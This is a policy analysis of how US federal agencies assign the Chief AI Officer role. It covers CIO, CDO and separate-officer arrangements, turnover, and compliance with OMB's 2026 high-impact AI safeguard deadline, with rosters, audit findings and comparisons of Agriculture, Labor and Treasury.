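The argument for program leaders is that they understand the consequences of mistakes. The manager of a benefits program, for example, knows which mistakes would hurt applicants and which the staff could easily correct. Vought told agencies to let trained officials at the lowest appropriate level accept the risks of AI uses, and encouraged agencies to pick officials accountable for the mission outcome. Program leaders can therefore have a large part in AI decisions without being the CAIO, although only the CAIO can waive a safeguard.

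The main objection to putting CDOs in charge is that most have small staffs. In the Deloitte survey, 57% had five or fewer full-time staff, up from 36% a year earlier, and some were worried about meeting the legal duties they already had. The share who worked with the private sector at least monthly fell from 72% to 57%. Hart saw this as a sign that agencies were combining roles faster than they were providing resources. The figures are rough because only about 23 of the 189 people surveyed (12%) replied, so a single answer could move a result by more than four percentage points.

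Knowledge of an agency's own data is also of limited use when the agency buys a finished AI product, because the vendor may not share the training data or the model. In that case, M-25-21 requires other kinds of testing for high-impact systems, such as querying the AI service and examining the answers. A CDO has no obvious advantage over a CIO in this testing. The survey recommended that agency leaders spell out the "distinct yet complementary" responsibilities of CDOs, CIOs and CAIOs, rather than put CDOs in charge of AI.

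Whoever leads AI in an agency needs both data and IT support. In GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA, Treasury CAIOs Talk Leadership, Governance Priorities*, the CIA's AI chief, Lakshmi Raman, said she works closely with the agency's CDO, who helps make data available in bulk, and with its CIO.

The Pentagon's experience shows the risk of understaffing AI oversight. By February 2026, the office it chose in 2022 to oversee the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions, according to a GAO review described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Those vacancies do not prove that combining data and AI was a mistake, since an agency can leave oversight jobs empty under any structure.

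Program leaders have the same conflict of interest as CIOs, perhaps a stronger one. A manager responsible for clearing a backlog has good reason to accept risks from an AI system that would clear it faster. Program managers also see only their own program, while the CAIO has to track high-impact AI across the agency. Their knowledge of the program is therefore a better reason to involve them in each decision than to make one of them the CAIO.

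## What the record of shared posts shows

In October 2026, one person clearly served as both CIO and CAIO at only three of the CAIO Council's 21 member agencies. At five, the CAIO was the official in charge of data, and at seven it was unclear who the CAIO was. Auditors and reporters have found failures under every arrangement, and their findings do not show that any one arrangement works better than the others.

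### Who held the posts in October 2026

The table covers the agencies listed on the Chief Artificial Intelligence Officers Council's *Leadership & Members* page in July 2026. Most of the current names come from GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, a roster last updated on October 19, 2026. The 2024 names come from an OMB list that MeriTalk published that year.

| Agency | CAIO on OMB's 2024 list | CAIO in October 2026 | Other current post |
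|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Brian Epley | Brian Epley | CIO |
| Health and Human Services | Micky Tripathi (acting) | David Hong (acting) | Acting CIO |
| Labor | Mangala Kuppa | Mangala Kuppa | CIO |
| Agriculture | Christopher Alvares | Christopher Alvares | CDO |
| NASA | Dave Salvagnini | Kevin Murphy (acting) | CDO |
| State | Matthew Graviss | Amy Ritualo (acting) | CDO |
| Transportation | Vinn White (acting) | Brian Brotsos (acting) | CDO |
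| War | Radha Plumb | Cameron Stanley | Head of the combined data, AI and digital office |
| Education | Gary Stevens | Vijay Sharma | Chief technology officer |
| EPA | Vaughn Noga | Niki Maslin | Chief technology officer |
| GSA | Zach Whitman | Zach Whitman | None confirmed |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Scott Flanders | Caroline Carusone | Program executive |
| Treasury | Todd Conklin | Paras Malik | Counselor to the Secretary |
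| Veterans Affairs | Charles Worthington | Kimberly McManus (acting) | None confirmed |
| Energy | Helena Fu | Unclear | Unclear |
| Homeland Security | Eric Hysen | Unclear | Unclear |
| Housing and Urban Development | Vinay Singh | Unclear | Unclear |
| Interior | Joan Mooney | Unclear | Unclear |
| Justice | Jonathan Mayer | Unclear | Unclear |
| National Science Foundation | Dorothy Aronson | Unclear | Unclear |
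| Office of Personnel Management | Guy Cavallo (acting) | Unclear | Unclear |

GovCIO Media relied on LinkedIn for some entries, including those for Education and Treasury. The Treasury Department has since identified Malik as CAIO, and its biographies name Sam Corcos as CIO. The Department of Labor's *AI Use Case Inventory* confirms Kuppa's two posts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is not on the roster, but *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that Carusone took over from Flanders, the CIO, in June.

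A CAIO post listed as "unclear" may still be filled. Interior and the Office of Personnel Management each named a CAIO in a compliance plan, but both people now give other job titles on LinkedIn. The National Science Foundation reportedly has an acting CAIO who does not appear on its website. Energy has a deputy CAIO but no known chief. At Homeland Security and Housing and Urban Development, the last known CAIO was also the CIO. Both departments now have new CIOs, who may or may not have also taken the AI post.

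At least 11 of the 21 agencies therefore have different people as CIO and CAIO. At least three have one person in both posts, and the number could be as high as ten if the CAIO is also the CIO in every unclear case. Five is a reasonable guess, assuming that Homeland Security and Housing and Urban Development still combine the posts.

### Turnover since 2024

Only four of the 21 people on OMB's 2024 list still held the post in October 2026: Alvares, Epley, Kuppa and Whitman. The change of administration explains part of the turnover, but people kept leaving afterwards. Antoine McCord became Homeland Security's CAIO in March 2025 and left the post in August 2026. An acting CAIO at the National Science Foundation left after nine months. Five of the 14 CAIOs identified in the table are acting, and Ritualo has been acting since January 2025.

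*Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (Brookings, 2026) covers 27 former CAIOs, so at least that many had left the role by October 2026. The study found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers, which would make sense because many of them held it alongside another post.

CIOs have not clearly taken over the chief AI officer role. GovCIO Media's *The CAIOs Leading Responsible AI Development Across Government*, a 2024 roster, covered 16 of the current member agencies. A CIO or acting CIO held the AI post at two of them, Commerce and Homeland Security. In October 2026, the confirmed number for the same 16 agencies was three, made up of Commerce, Labor, and Health and Human Services. It was unclear whether a CIO still held the post at Homeland Security. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which the 2024 roster did not cover, moved the post away from its CIO.

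### The Brookings comparison of the two councils

Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found a much larger change in another Brookings study, *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, which compared 17 council members from the Biden era with nine from the Trump era. They reported that 19% of the Biden-era members had come from a government job, against 89% of the Trump-era members. The newer group also leaned more towards cybersecurity, CIO, data and operational backgrounds. The researchers inferred that the council had become less concerned with building governance and more with getting AI into use.

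The sample is too weak to support that conclusion. Six of the nine "Trump-era" members (Alvares, Conklin, Epley, Fu, Mayer and Stevens) were already on OMB's list in 2024, under Biden. Mayer left the Justice Department in early 2025. Kuppa appears only in the Biden-era group but was still Labor's CAIO in October 2026. The sample also includes two secretaries of state, Antony Blinken and Marco Rubio, although the State Department's CAIOs were Graviss and then Ritualo.

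Another problem with the figures for previous jobs is that Denford and his coauthors classified Biden-era members by their last role before joining the council, but Trump-era members by their current role. According to GovCIO Media's 2024 roster, at least eight of the 17 Biden-era members were already working in the federal government when they became CAIOs. Worthington, for instance, had been chief technology officer at Veterans Affairs since 2017. The 19% figure is hard to reconcile with this roster unless "previous job" meant something narrower. In a group of nine, each person also accounts for 11 percentage points.

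OMB's priorities changed between M-24-10 and M-25-21, as Denford and colleagues argue, but their data do not establish that the council's membership changed to match.

### Whether control of budgets speeds adoption

If money were the main obstacle, agencies whose CIO is also CAIO should adopt AI faster. Some evidence suggests that money matters. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which drew on interviews with current and former technologists from eight agencies, reports that some senior officials were interested in AI but could not divert funds from more urgent work. Contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed AI uses for which agencies gave this information, so a CIO's say over IT contracts could affect most of them.

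But putting the CIO in charge of AI would not in itself solve the problems, because a CIO faces many of the same limits as anyone else. Federal budgeting starts a year and a half before the fiscal year, so agencies have to forecast their AI needs far in advance. Officials at Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security, GSA and Veterans Affairs told GAO that their problems in buying AI included trouble getting access to experts, slow traditional purchasing and uncertain prices.

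The size of an agency's inventory is also not a good measure of how fast it adopts AI. NASA reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. A NASA spokeswoman said there had been no major change in actual use. The agency had started to include research and development uses it previously left out.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission no longer has its CIO serve as CAIO, but it is trying another way to connect AI with spending by combining its boards for AI governance, data governance and investment review. This could give AI officials a voice in budget decisions without one person holding both posts.

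### Whether a separate officer is a better check on risk

The best common test is OMB's April 2026 deadline for high-impact AI safeguards. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The table gives some of the results and lists each CAIO's other post as of October, unless stated otherwise. A few agencies may have had a different arrangement in April.

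| Agency | CAIO's other post | Result in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | CIO | Said all safeguards were in place for its one high-impact use |
| Commerce | CIO | No public update |
| Homeland Security | CIO (until August) | No public update |
| NASA | CDO | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but had not finished an independent review |
| State | CDO | Retired one use; gave no information on an appeal process for two others |
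| EPA | Chief technology officer | Reclassified one use; another did not yet meet all requirements |
| Veterans Affairs | None confirmed | Completed the entries for 90 deployed uses; withdrew or retired four |
| Energy | Unclear | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |

Among agencies whose CIO is in charge of AI, one reported full compliance and two reported nothing, so having a CIO in charge does not predict whether an agency reports compliance. Veterans Affairs appears to have done well with a much larger number of systems. But Alder reported that its inspector general found the department had given clinical staff AI chat tools without proper oversight, which created "risks for patient safety". A completed inventory is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards work.

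Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, while McCord was still CIO and CAIO. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes several unexplained changes. Customs and Border Protection decided that a mobile identity tool for travelers was not high-impact and deleted the risk information it had supplied. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a license plate tool from deployment back to a pilot and deleted its risk entries too. The department also retired a tool, in use since 2019, that scored how likely noncitizens were to evade detection.

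Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that had lost their higher-risk label. Agencies most often argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. This is the kind of change one might worry about if the official responsible for a system also judged its risks. But the inventory does not show who made each decision, and EPA and Energy also reclassified systems under different arrangements.

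Waivers have been much rarer. The one FedScoop described was for a document search tool at Energy's Los Alamos laboratory, which Energy did not classify as high-impact. So there is little evidence on whether a CIO would grant waivers too freely. For now, the decision about whether a system counts as high-impact matters more. Most agencies said in their 2025 compliance plans that the CAIO would lead this tracking, though Alder found that some had more elaborate procedures than others.

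Earlier audits also found problems, both where one official held the two posts and where the posts were separate. At Homeland Security, where Hysen had been both CIO and CAIO, the inspector general found that AI governance still had gaps, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. The Pentagon had a separate AI office, but delays in issuing that office's founding documents caused confusion between it and the CIO's office, ExecutiveGov reported in 2024. An agency that separates the posts has to define which duties belong to each.

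Having no clear AI leader may be worse than either arrangement. Justice had no known CAIO and had posted no update by the time of FedScoop's April report. Biometric Update's *FBI's AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn't keeping up* reported that, shortly before the deadline, outside analysts found that the FBI, part of Justice, had not completed the required steps for any of its deployed high-impact uses. But Justice also has an unusually large number of high-impact uses, with 114 in the 2025 inventory.

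### Whether one person has time for both jobs

The most direct evidence is still Hysen's estimate that AI took more than half his time when he was also CIO. Some officials have even more to do. At the Federal Trade Commission, which is not on the council's list, Marco Peraza is chief AI officer, acting CIO and CDO.

A full-time CAIO would still need staff. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at Agriculture, said that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a person involved in AI tasks (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He favored giving AI tools minimal privileges and monitoring them continuously. Brookings counted only 160 federal listings for full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its April 2026 report.

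The roster shows one practical weakness of combined posts. When McCord left Homeland Security and Eric Sidle left Housing and Urban Development, each department lost its CIO and CAIO at once. Each then found a CIO, which the law requires, but it became unclear who held the AI post. The same uncertainty followed Barbaccia's departure from OMB. A separate AI post can also stay empty, as Justice's apparently has since Mayer left.

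### Agriculture, Labor and Treasury compared

Each of these three departments has a different arrangement. The table's 2022 figures are from GAO. The 2025 figures for Agriculture and Treasury are from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register built from OMB's data, and those for Labor are from the department's own inventory page.

| | Agriculture | Labor | Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
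| Who is CAIO | The CDO | The CIO | A separate officer |
| AI uses, fiscal year 2022 | 36 | 6 | 25 |
| AI uses, 2025 inventory | 162 | 28 | 129 |
| High-impact uses | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Safeguards due April 2026 | Not in place, according to its inspector general | In place, according to the department | No public result known |
| Waivers | None known | None known | None known |
| Known holders of the AI post | 1 | 2 | 3 |

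The inventories grew at similar rates: 4.5 times at Agriculture, 4.7 at Labor and 5.2 at Treasury. These rates don't support the idea that a CIO with budget powers brings in AI faster, though changes in the reporting rules make the figures rough. Labor's count of 28 uses also excludes 14 groups of commercial tools that the department lists separately.

Agriculture looks worst on safeguards. The department's inspector general found in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) that 73 of the department's 82 operational AI uses had started without a formal security authorization. The inspectors also picked eight uses that might be high-impact and found that the CIO's office had not done or documented the required reviews. The department missed December 2025 deadlines to update its internal policies and to write one on generative AI. The inspectors said this was because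 it had put adoption ahead of security and governance.

The CIO's office was responsible for the missing authorizations and reviews, so it would be unfair to blame them on having the CDO as CAIO. The office accepted all four of the report's recommendations and plans to bring the two officials' work together. Every IT purchase will need an AI checklist, and the CAIO or a delegate will approve or reject the submission. This would give Agriculture's CAIO a power over purchases that M-25-21 does not provide. The department also agreed to use an impact assessment template that the CAIO Council developed, an example of the council's work reaching an agency.

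Labor reported its better result itself, while USDA OIG examined Agriculture's records directly, so an equally close inspection of Labor might also find problems. The totals are also uncertain. Agriculture relies on the owners of AI systems to report them, and its inspector general could not verify that the list was complete. In a review of the Internal Revenue Service, a Treasury bureau, GAO recommended better quality checks and clearer communication so that the inventory would include every use.

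The departments also do different work. Many of Labor's systems classify survey answers, such as job titles and injury reports, for economic statistics, and its one high-impact use removes personal information from text. Treasury's responsibilities include tax collection, and Agriculture's include food safety. An agency may have fewer high-impact systems simply because of the work it does, and a department with more staff can complete more reviews whoever leads them.

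Treasury's arrangement has also changed over time. Conklin was also a cybersecurity official, and Brian Peretti served as both chief technology officer and CAIO, according to FedScoop's *Two top tech officials are out at Treasury, sources say*. The growth in Treasury's inventory since 2022 therefore cannot be attributed to having a separate CAIO.

A stronger test would follow one agency before and after it moved the AI post, since the agency's mission would stay much the same. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved its post in June 2026, but it also reorganized the CIO's office that month, and its latest inventory has only four entries.
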